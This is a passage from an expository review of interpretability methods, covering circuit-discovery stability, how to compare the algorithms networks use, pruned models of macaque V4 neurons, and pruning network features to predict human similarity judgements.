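In the largest model, adding the connections that ACDC had found for one condition raised accuracy by 0.756 on that condition and by 0.733 on the others. Transfer efficiency, the second gain divided by the first, was therefore 97 per cent. The smallest model had the lowest figure, 81 per cent. Transfer efficiency would be close to 0 if the added connections served only one kind of word, so these supposedly specialised connections helped with all words about equally. They were also unstable, as only 1 to 2 per cent of them appeared in all three searches for their condition, compared with 57 to 82 per cent of the connections that all conditions shared.

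To check that the procedure could detect a difference when one existed, small transformers were also trained to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two behaviors relied on different components, and the procedure detected the difference.

These experiments are good evidence that different sets of connections don't imply different mechanisms, at least for this narrow copying task. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The evidence that all the circuits carry out one computation is less direct. In one test, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the model's internal state at the last word with the state from a prompt whose words had a different frequency. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the replacement at least 94 per cent of the time. By the later layers,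 however, that state may already contain the answer. If so, the result would show that the model represents the answer in the same form for all words, but the model could still reach it by different steps. The experiments also don't show whether the circuits differ in which word positions they use or in features within a component.

Equal accuracy doesn't show that two networks compute the same thing. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two rely on counting. They built each algorithm into 100 transformers, and all 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate.

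Their method estimates whether two models use the same algorithm without anyone having to describe it. It makes a variant of each model by changing components that don't affect the task. It then asks whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, where closeness means how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other. If the two models use the same algorithm, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time. After *n* rounds with two comparisons each, the score is

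1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|,

where *s* is the number of comparisons in which the model's own variant was closer. With ten rounds, *s* = 10 gives a score of 1 and *s* = 20 gives 0.

Pairs with the same algorithm scored high. Sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with counting algorithms. On the task with Mary and John, where earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits, pairs averaged 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. However, two GPT-2 models unexpectedly resembled particular Pythia models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

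The method worked where Sun and Toneva knew the right answer, so it is a promising way to compare two circuits that perform equally well. But making variants of a real language model requires already knowing which components matter for the task. They also compared separate models rather than two subnetworks of the same model, so an analyst should first try the method on subnetworks whose mechanisms are known to differ.

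A quicker check is to compare the subsets' mistakes on new inputs. Suppose two subsets each answer 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will give the same answer 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time. If they agree on 98 per cent, they make mostly the same mistakes, as expected if they carry out the same computation. Subsets that compute different things can also make the same mistakes because some questions are harder, so the most useful inputs are those on which the two proposed mechanisms would give different answers.

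### Reporting a set of solutions

An analyst who has found several solutions can report all of them together. Suppose five searches return {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, C}, {A, E, F, G} and {A, B, D}, and all are sufficient. The sizes range from three to four, and the selection frequencies are:

| Feature | Share of solutions that contain it |
|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 |
| B | 4 of 5 |
| C | 2 of 5 |
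| D | 2 of 5 |
| E, F and G | 1 of 5 each |

Only feature A could be necessary. C and D never occur together, and each occurs only with B, so they may be substitutes. If their activations are strongly correlated, the analyst can count them as one group, as Faletto and Bien do. That group appears in four of the five solutions.

The features that every solution shares should be tested on their own, because they may not be sufficient. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, the connections common to all five conditions kept only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. The connections that appeared in at least three of the five closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in all but the smallest model. A majority vote can also fail. In the invented example, it returns {A, B}, which may be insufficient because some solutions use C and others use D, so neither gets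 a majority.

A feature A that appears in every solution found may still be absent from solutions that the search missed. If a tenth of all runs would end at a solution without A, there is a 12 per cent chance that 20 independent runs would all end at solutions containing it (0.9²⁰ = 0.12). Forbidding A and searching again is a better test, although a failed search doesn't prove that no solution without A exists. The analyst can call A necessary if blocking sets show that it is in every solution, or if there are few enough candidates for an exhaustive search and that search shows the same. Otherwise, it is more accurate to report that no search found a solution without A, along with the number of searches and the methods used.

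## Pruned models of visual neurons and human judgements

One project on the macaque brain combined most of these steps. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues built a separate small network for each of 219 neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex whose neurons respond to edges, curves, textures and colours. They then examined the parts of one of these networks to find out how it detects dots. All numbers for the project come from the 2023 preprint.

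### A large model of V4

The training recordings came from 44 sessions with three monkeys and covered about 78,000 different pictures. A typical session had about 50 neurons and 2,000 pictures. The electrodes might not record the same neurons from one day to the next, so Cowley and colleagues treated every session as a new set of neurons with its own linear readout.

They took feature maps from a middle layer of a frozen ResNet-50. A linear readout from these maps explained 45 per cent of the variance in the median neuron's responses, after a correction for noise. They then put 25 small networks between the maps and the readouts, trained them on the recordings and averaged their predictions. This ensemble, which has 60 million parameters, explained 60 per cent. Part of the improvement came from the choice of training pictures, which included photographs for which the networks' predictions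 differed most and "gaudy" versions of photographs, in which every red, green and blue value is either 0 or 255.

These scores are hard to compare with scores from other studies, because Cowley and colleagues used a newer noise correction that gives values about 0.15 lower than the usual one. On another laboratory's V4 recordings, the same kind of ResNet-50 readout scored 0.73 with the usual correction and 0.59 with the newer one.

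### Distillation before pruning

Cowley and colleagues wanted a model small enough for a person to look at every filter. They chose a network with five convolutional layers of 100 filters each, followed by a readout with a weight for every position in every map. Those layer sizes give about 136,000 weights, far too many to fit with the pictures from one session. The network explained only 11 per cent of the variance when they trained it directly on the recordings.

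They therefore used distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the predictions of a large one (the teacher). The ensemble predicted each neuron's response to 12 million photographs, and a student learned from these predictions. A teacher can make predictions for any number of photographs, and unlike a neuron's responses, its predictions don't vary when a photograph is shown again. But a student also learns its teacher's errors. The ensemble misses about 40 per cent of the repeatable variance in the neurons' responses, and its predictions contain no information about what it misses.

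The next step was to prune each student:

1. Run the student on 5,000 photographs and record the output of every filter.
2. In the last layer, rank the filters by how much their output varies across the photographs.
3. Remove as many of the lowest-ranked filters as possible while the rest still explain at least 90 per cent of the variance in the layer's original output.
4. Do the same in the layer before, and continue back to the first.
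5. Retrain what is left on the 12 million labelled photographs.

The resulting compact models have a median of 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the ensemble, and about 5,000 times fewer parameters. They explain 55 per cent of the variance in the median neuron's responses.

The preprint's main text says that pruning stopped when accuracy had fallen by 5 per cent relative to the ensemble, but its methods section gives the 90 per cent rule in step 3. These two rules could produce models of different sizes. Accuracy actually fell from 0.60 to 0.55, which is 5 percentage points of variance, or 8 per cent of the ensemble's score.

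BOLDreams also ranked filters by how much they vary, a measure that ignores the target. This is less of a problem here because the whole student has already learned to predict one neuron, so a filter that varies a lot is more likely to affect that prediction.

The median of 164 filters is still not a minimum, and it depends on the pruning order. When Cowley and colleagues pruned from the first layer to the last instead, the median was 264. Both orders left many filters in the early layers and few in the later ones. In the smaller models, each of the first three layers kept about 50 filters, and the fourth and fifth kept only five to ten. Cowley and colleagues call this sudden narrowing the "consolidation step" and consider it a hallmark of processing in V4. However, any network with a single output can be expected to narrow somewhat, so the shape alone is weak evidence about the brain.

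They also found that the early layers of different neurons' models resembled each other much more than the later layers did. To test whether all the neurons could share their early filters, they trained one model for all 219 neurons, with the first three layers in common. Ten filters in each shared layer were enough to beat the ResNet-50 readout, and accuracy began to level off at around 50 filters per layer. The model did worse when the shared filters kept their random starting values, so training them matters. This suggests that V4 neurons differ mainly in how they combine a shared set of simple features.

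### Tests on real neurons

Cowley and colleagues used the compact models to choose or alter pictures, then showed these pictures to two of the monkeys in later sessions. Because the researchers might not find the same neurons again, they matched each newly recorded neuron to the model that best predicted its responses to other pictures.

| Pictures shown | Average change in response | Compared with |
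|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the highest predicted response out of 500,000 | +137% | Random photographs |
| Pictures synthesised to give the highest predicted response | +153% | Random photographs |
| Photographs slightly altered to raise the prediction | +84% | The unaltered photographs |
| Photographs slightly altered to lower the prediction | −33% | The unaltered photographs |
| Best photographs, blurred in patches the model picked out | −46% | The same photographs, not blurred |
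| Best photographs, blurred in random patches | −4% | The same photographs, not blurred |

The slight alterations changed the pixels by about 4 per cent of the brightness range on average, so the pictures still looked much the same. The blurring test has the best control, because the same number of pixels were blurred in both conditions and only the choice of patches differed.

The models predicted that the synthesised pictures would produce 112 more spikes per second than the best photographs, but the neurons responded about equally to both. For the synthesised pictures, *R*² was −26, so the squared errors were 27 times as large as those from always predicting the average response. The models could therefore find pictures that excite a neuron strongly, but they couldn't predict how strongly when the pictures were very unlike photographs.

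Success in these tests supports a model's predictions but not its explanation of how the neuron works. The same is true of the pictures that Lappe and colleagues chose.

### How one model detects dots

Cowley and colleagues picked a compact model whose preferred pictures were full of dots. Artificial pictures confirmed that it responds most to three or four small dots to the right of centre. To find out which filters make it selective for the size of a dot, they ablated each filter in turn by setting its weights to zero, presented single dots of different sizes, and calculated

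dot size invariance = sum of (*r*′ − *r*)² / sum of *r*².

Here *r* is the intact model's response to one dot size minus its average response to all sizes, and *r*′ is the same quantity after the ablation. Subtracting the averages is necessary because some ablations shift every response by the same amount without changing the selectivity.

Suppose the intact model responds to a tiny, a small and a large dot with 20, 80 and 20 spikes per second. The average is 40, so the values of *r* are −20, 40 and −20. If an ablation makes all three responses equal, the index is 1. If it halves the selectivity, changing the responses to 30, 60 and 30, the values of *r*′ are −10, 20 and −10, and the index is only 600/2,400 = 0.25. Cowley and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as weak contributions, but an ablation can remove up to 70 per cent of the selectivity and still have an index below 0.5.

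Removing one filter in the fourth layer almost eliminated the model's selectivity for dot size. No single filter in the third layer had such a strong effect, so the researchers removed third-layer filters one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal raised the index least. This is backward elimination with dot-size selectivity as the target. They could remove 40 of the 54 filters with little effect, and only about ten mattered for this selectivity. The others may well matter for the model's responses to photographs, for example by suppressing responses to background texture.

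Cowley and colleagues examined six of the important filters closely. Four respond to the curves at the upper left, upper right, lower left and lower right of a dot. The other two give negative outputs at large edges. The model then adds the six outputs at each position and sets negative totals to zero.

A small dot passes because its four curves are close together, so the four positive outputs fall on the same positions and add up. It also has no large edges to cause much inhibition. A large dot activates the same four filters, but their outputs land in different places, and its large edges cause strong inhibition. A tiny dot activates all of the filters too weakly to pass.

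Suppose, for illustration, that each curve filter contributes 1 wherever it responds. For a small dot, all four contributions meet at one position, and with inhibition of 0.5 the total is 3.5. For a large dot, each of four separate positions receives a contribution of 1 and inhibition of 1, so every total is 0. The fourth-layer filter therefore receives a signal only for the small dot.

None of the early filters is shaped like a dot, so anyone searching the early layers for a dot-shaped filter would have concluded that this model has no dot detector. The model's preference for several dots arises even later, in the fifth layer and the readout, which respond to the outline of the whole region that contains dots. Around a single dot, this outline is small and partly falls in an area that inhibits the model's response. Around many dots, it extends beyond the area that the readout covers.

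### Whether V4 works this way

The compact model takes the image itself as input, its weights started at random values, and training continued after pruning, so it is not a part of ResNet-50 or of the ensemble. We therefore can't infer from its dot circuit how either of the larger networks predicts the neuron. The model does show that about 160 filters can predict V4 responses nearly as well as the best available model. Before this work, it was reasonable to think that such accuracy required millions of parameters.

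Experiments on language models suggest that a student may not compute its answers the way its teacher does. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compared GPT-2 with a distilled version with only six layers. The student lost the circuit for choosing between names such as Mary and John, but kept a compressed form of the circuit for another task, in different layers. *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) points out that most research on distillation measures only accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the reasoning behind an image network's decisions passes to its student.

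One can instead train the student to imitate its teacher's internal activations. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) pairs attention heads in a teacher and a student language model when ablating them has similar effects, then trains the student's heads to produce activations similar to the teacher's. On two tasks, this worked better than copying the outputs, although it changed only 11 to 15 per cent of the student's heads. It would not settle the question for V4, because the teacher ensemble is only a model of the neurons.

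Cowley and colleagues used the recordings to test directly whether V4 neurons detect dots. The neuron behind the model described above was in a different animal, so they tested five other compact models that looked like dot detectors. The five neurons that best matched these models responded selectively to the position, size and number of dots, though one responded no more strongly to the synthesised pictures than to ordinary photographs. V4 therefore contains neurons that detect dots, but they might do so with ring-shaped inputs or in some other way that produces the same responses.

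The circuit thus offers a fairly specific hypothesis about V4, that neurons responding to curves excite a neuron selective for small dots, while neurons responding to large edges inhibit it. Cowley and colleagues suggest testing such predictions by tracing connections and disturbing particular neurons. An easier first step would be to train several student models for the same neuron from different random weights. If only some developed this arrangement, the recordings would not favour it over the alternatives, since equally good subnetworks can differ greatly.

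### Selecting or reweighting features for similarity judgements

A second line of research uses human judgements as the target. Participants rate how similar pairs of pictures are. Researchers compute the similarity between a network's features for the two pictures in each pair, then measure how well these similarities match the participants' ratings.

The match is usually far from perfect, and one way to improve it is to give some features more weight. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths introduced this method in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017). It predicts the rating as

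similarity = *w*₁*f*₁ⱼ*f*₁ₖ + *w*₂*f*₂ⱼ*f*₂ₖ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙⱼ*f*ₙₖ,

where *f*₁ⱼ is the first feature's value for picture *j*. A ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, fits the *w*s to the ratings. The reweighted features explained nearly twice as much of the variance as the originals.

In *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs* (2023), Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the poor match. The network may already weight the relevant features correctly, but hundreds of irrelevant ones may obscure them. If so, removing features should work better than reweighting them.

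Pruning can improve a prediction based on unweighted similarity because it removes irrelevant features that would otherwise count toward the similarity. A fitted readout can instead give such features a weight of zero. Suppose people judge similarity only by shape, and the network's measure is the sum of two uncorrelated parts with equal variance, one for shape and one for background. The full measure explains half of the variance in people's ratings, and pruning the background features lets it explain all of the variance.

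Tarigopula and colleagues used the 4,096 neurons in the last layer before the output of VGG-19, an image network, to predict ratings of every pair of pictures within each of six sets of 120. They ranked the neurons by how much *R*² fell when each was removed, then added them to an empty set in that order and kept the subset with the highest *R*². They selected neurons using 96 pictures and tested them on the other 24, repeating this so that each picture was used for testing once.

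| Picture set | All 4,096 features | Ridge reweighting | Lasso with positive weights | Pruned | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 807 |
| Vehicles | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 647 |
| Fruits | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 563 |
| Furniture | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 557 |
| Various | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 830 |
| Vegetables | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 605 |

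Pruning scored highest in every row. Its lead over the lasso on fruits and furniture is only 0.01, while scores varied by 0.07 or more between test sets, so those two rows are effectively ties. The improvement over the full layer is more convincing because it appeared in all six sets on new pictures. In a separate experiment, it also carried over to new people. Features selected with one group's ratings raised *R*² for a second group, who had rated different pictures, from 0.22 to 0.25. Features selected with the second group's ratings raised *R*² for the first from 0.25 to 0.29.

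Ridge reweighting did worse than no reweighting in three of the six sets. The 96 training pictures give 4,560 pairs, only slightly more than the 4,096 weights to be fitted, so the method may have overfitted.

Tarigopula and colleagues also reweighted the features left after pruning. This lowered the scores on all six sets, for example from 0.41 to 0.30 on vegetables with ridge regression. They conclude that the selected features already have the right weights. But the features had been selected using the same training pictures, so fitting to those pictures again may only have increased overfitting. In a control experiment, reweighting often helped random sets of features of the same size, which is some evidence against this explanation, though the random sets also had more room for improvement, so the control does not settle the question.

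The rule for choosing the subset's size matters here too. Tarigopula and colleagues kept the set with the best fit, whereas a search for the smallest sufficient subset would stop as soon as it matched the full layer. In their comparison of algorithms for animals, backward elimination reached the same 0.75 with about 408 of the 4,096 features, while another search kept only about 70 and scored 0.62, slightly above the full layer's 0.60. About 70 features were therefore sufficient for animals, though the best prediction took several hundred. The second search did badly on the mixed set of pictures, where it kept 116 features and scored 0.19, against 0.45 for the full layer.

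### What pruning revealed about the features

Pruning leaves the surviving activations unchanged, so one can pass them to the network's output layer and measure how well it classifies images. The pruned versions of VGG-19 still classified 56 to 66 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with about 74 per cent for the full network. After ridge reweighting, accuracy was at most 9 per cent. Many of the features that explain similarity are therefore also useful for telling categories apart, which would not have been apparent from the ridge weights.

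The comparison somewhat understates how well reweighted networks can classify. Ridge regression gives some features negative weights, which reverse their effect on the output layer, and that layer was not refitted. When Tarigopula and colleagues allowed only positive weights, the reweighted network classified almost as well as the pruned ones.

The researchers also examined each network's errors, counting a picture as an error when the right category was not among the network's five best guesses. When the picture did not show an animal, the full network called it an animal 5 per cent of the time, and the network pruned for animals did so 30 per cent of the time. When the picture did show an animal, the full network chose a wrong animal 69 per cent of the time, and the pruned network did so 91 per cent of the time. The selected features evidently push the output towards animals in general,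 without making the network better at recognising them.

Pruning also changed how the network groups animals it was not pruned on. Tarigopula and colleagues clustered 398 animal categories by the similarity of their features and compared the clusters with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. With six clusters, pruning raised the overlap with neighbouring WordNet categories from 0.20 to 0.30. Pruning with ratings of 120 pictures thus kept features that also separate birds from fish and reptiles in unrated pictures.

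The names of the selected features can be misleading. In a test with brain data, the target was how similarly a brain region responded to different pictures, and the features were VGG-19's 1,000 category outputs. For the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, the best fit on one set of pictures used seven outputs: geyser, volcano, killer whale, steel arch bridge, strainer and two kinds of locomotive. Tarigopula and colleagues say only that these outputs vary across the pictures in a similar way to the region's activity, which doesn't mean that the region detects locomotives. The fit used all the pictures, with none held back for testing, and predictions for this region were weak.

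### Different features for different categories

If people compare fruits by different properties than furniture, the selected features should differ. In *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings*, Flechas Manrique, Bao and colleagues (2023) tested this with GloVe, a model that represents each word by 300 numbers, or features. They applied the same pruning method to people's similarity ratings for words in eight categories. It kept between 58 and 131 features on average, depending on the category. Predictions for left-out words improved in all eight categories, though the improvement for fruit could have been due to chance. For birds, the correlation between predictions and ratings rose from 0.20 to 0.37.

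No feature was selected for more than six of the eight categories. This alone does not show that people use different properties for each category, because a search can return different features even for the same target. Flechas Manrique and colleagues report that the number of selected features was stable when they left out different words, but the features themselves may have changed.

A further test used the 60 highest-ranked features for each category to predict how people had rated 535 other words on 65 properties. The features selected for fruits and vegetables were best at predicting ratings related to taste, those for professions were best for social and cognitive properties, and those for vehicles and sports were best for movement. This test gives better evidence because each category had the same number of features, so the number of features can't explain these differences.

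In *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024) reused the six picture sets and pruned whole feature maps in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. They scored each map by how much removing it reduced the match with human ratings. The maps' scores for fruits correlated with their scores for vegetables at 0.48 in one version of the network and 0.67 in another, whereas most other pairs of categories had correlations between −0.2 and 0.2. Selecting maps improved predictions in all six categories, and in every other architecture they tried. But they held back individual pairs of pictures, so the same picture could appear in both training and test pairs, which made the test easier than predicting ratings for new pictures.

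Because a feature map preserves positions, Truong and colleagues could also show which parts of a picture matter for comparing it with others. In a picture of a truck with colourful peppers on its side, a model of human gaze predicted that people would look at the peppers, while the feature maps that mattered for similarity highlighted the wheels. This makes sense because the lower part of a vehicle distinguishes trucks from trains and motorcycles. Fitting 4,096 weights on products of features doesn't directly show which parts of a picture matter.

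These highlights depend on the backbone as well as on the people making the judgements. Truong and colleagues compared two copies of VGG-16, trained on different sets of photographs, that were used to predict the same human judgements. The two networks' highlights for the same picture had a median correlation of 0.80 for animals but only 0.56 for vegetables. In every category except animals, about a tenth of the pictures had correlations below 0.2.

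### Pruning the rest of the network

All of these selections come from one layer, and the network still has to compute the layers below it. Truong and Hasson (2024), in *Pruning sparse features for cognitive modeling*, pruned an entire VGG-16 for the animal ratings. In each layer, they removed the neurons and maps that were most often zero, stopping before the match with the ratings fell below the full network's *R*² of 0.54.

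They could shrink the whole network only by a factor of 1.6. The order in which they pruned the layers again affected what was left. They removed parts of 7 of the 15 layers when they started from the last layer and parts of 11 when they started from the first, although both versions were equally compressed. The first three layers, which detect simple visual features, stayed complete.

A fifth of the neurons in one late layer can therefore predict the animal ratings better than the whole layer does, but computing those neurons' activations may still take more than half of the network. The share of the network needed could be smaller, because Truong and Hasson chose what to remove by how rarely it was active and used the ratings only to decide when to stop. A search that ranked every filter by its effect on the ratings might remove more.
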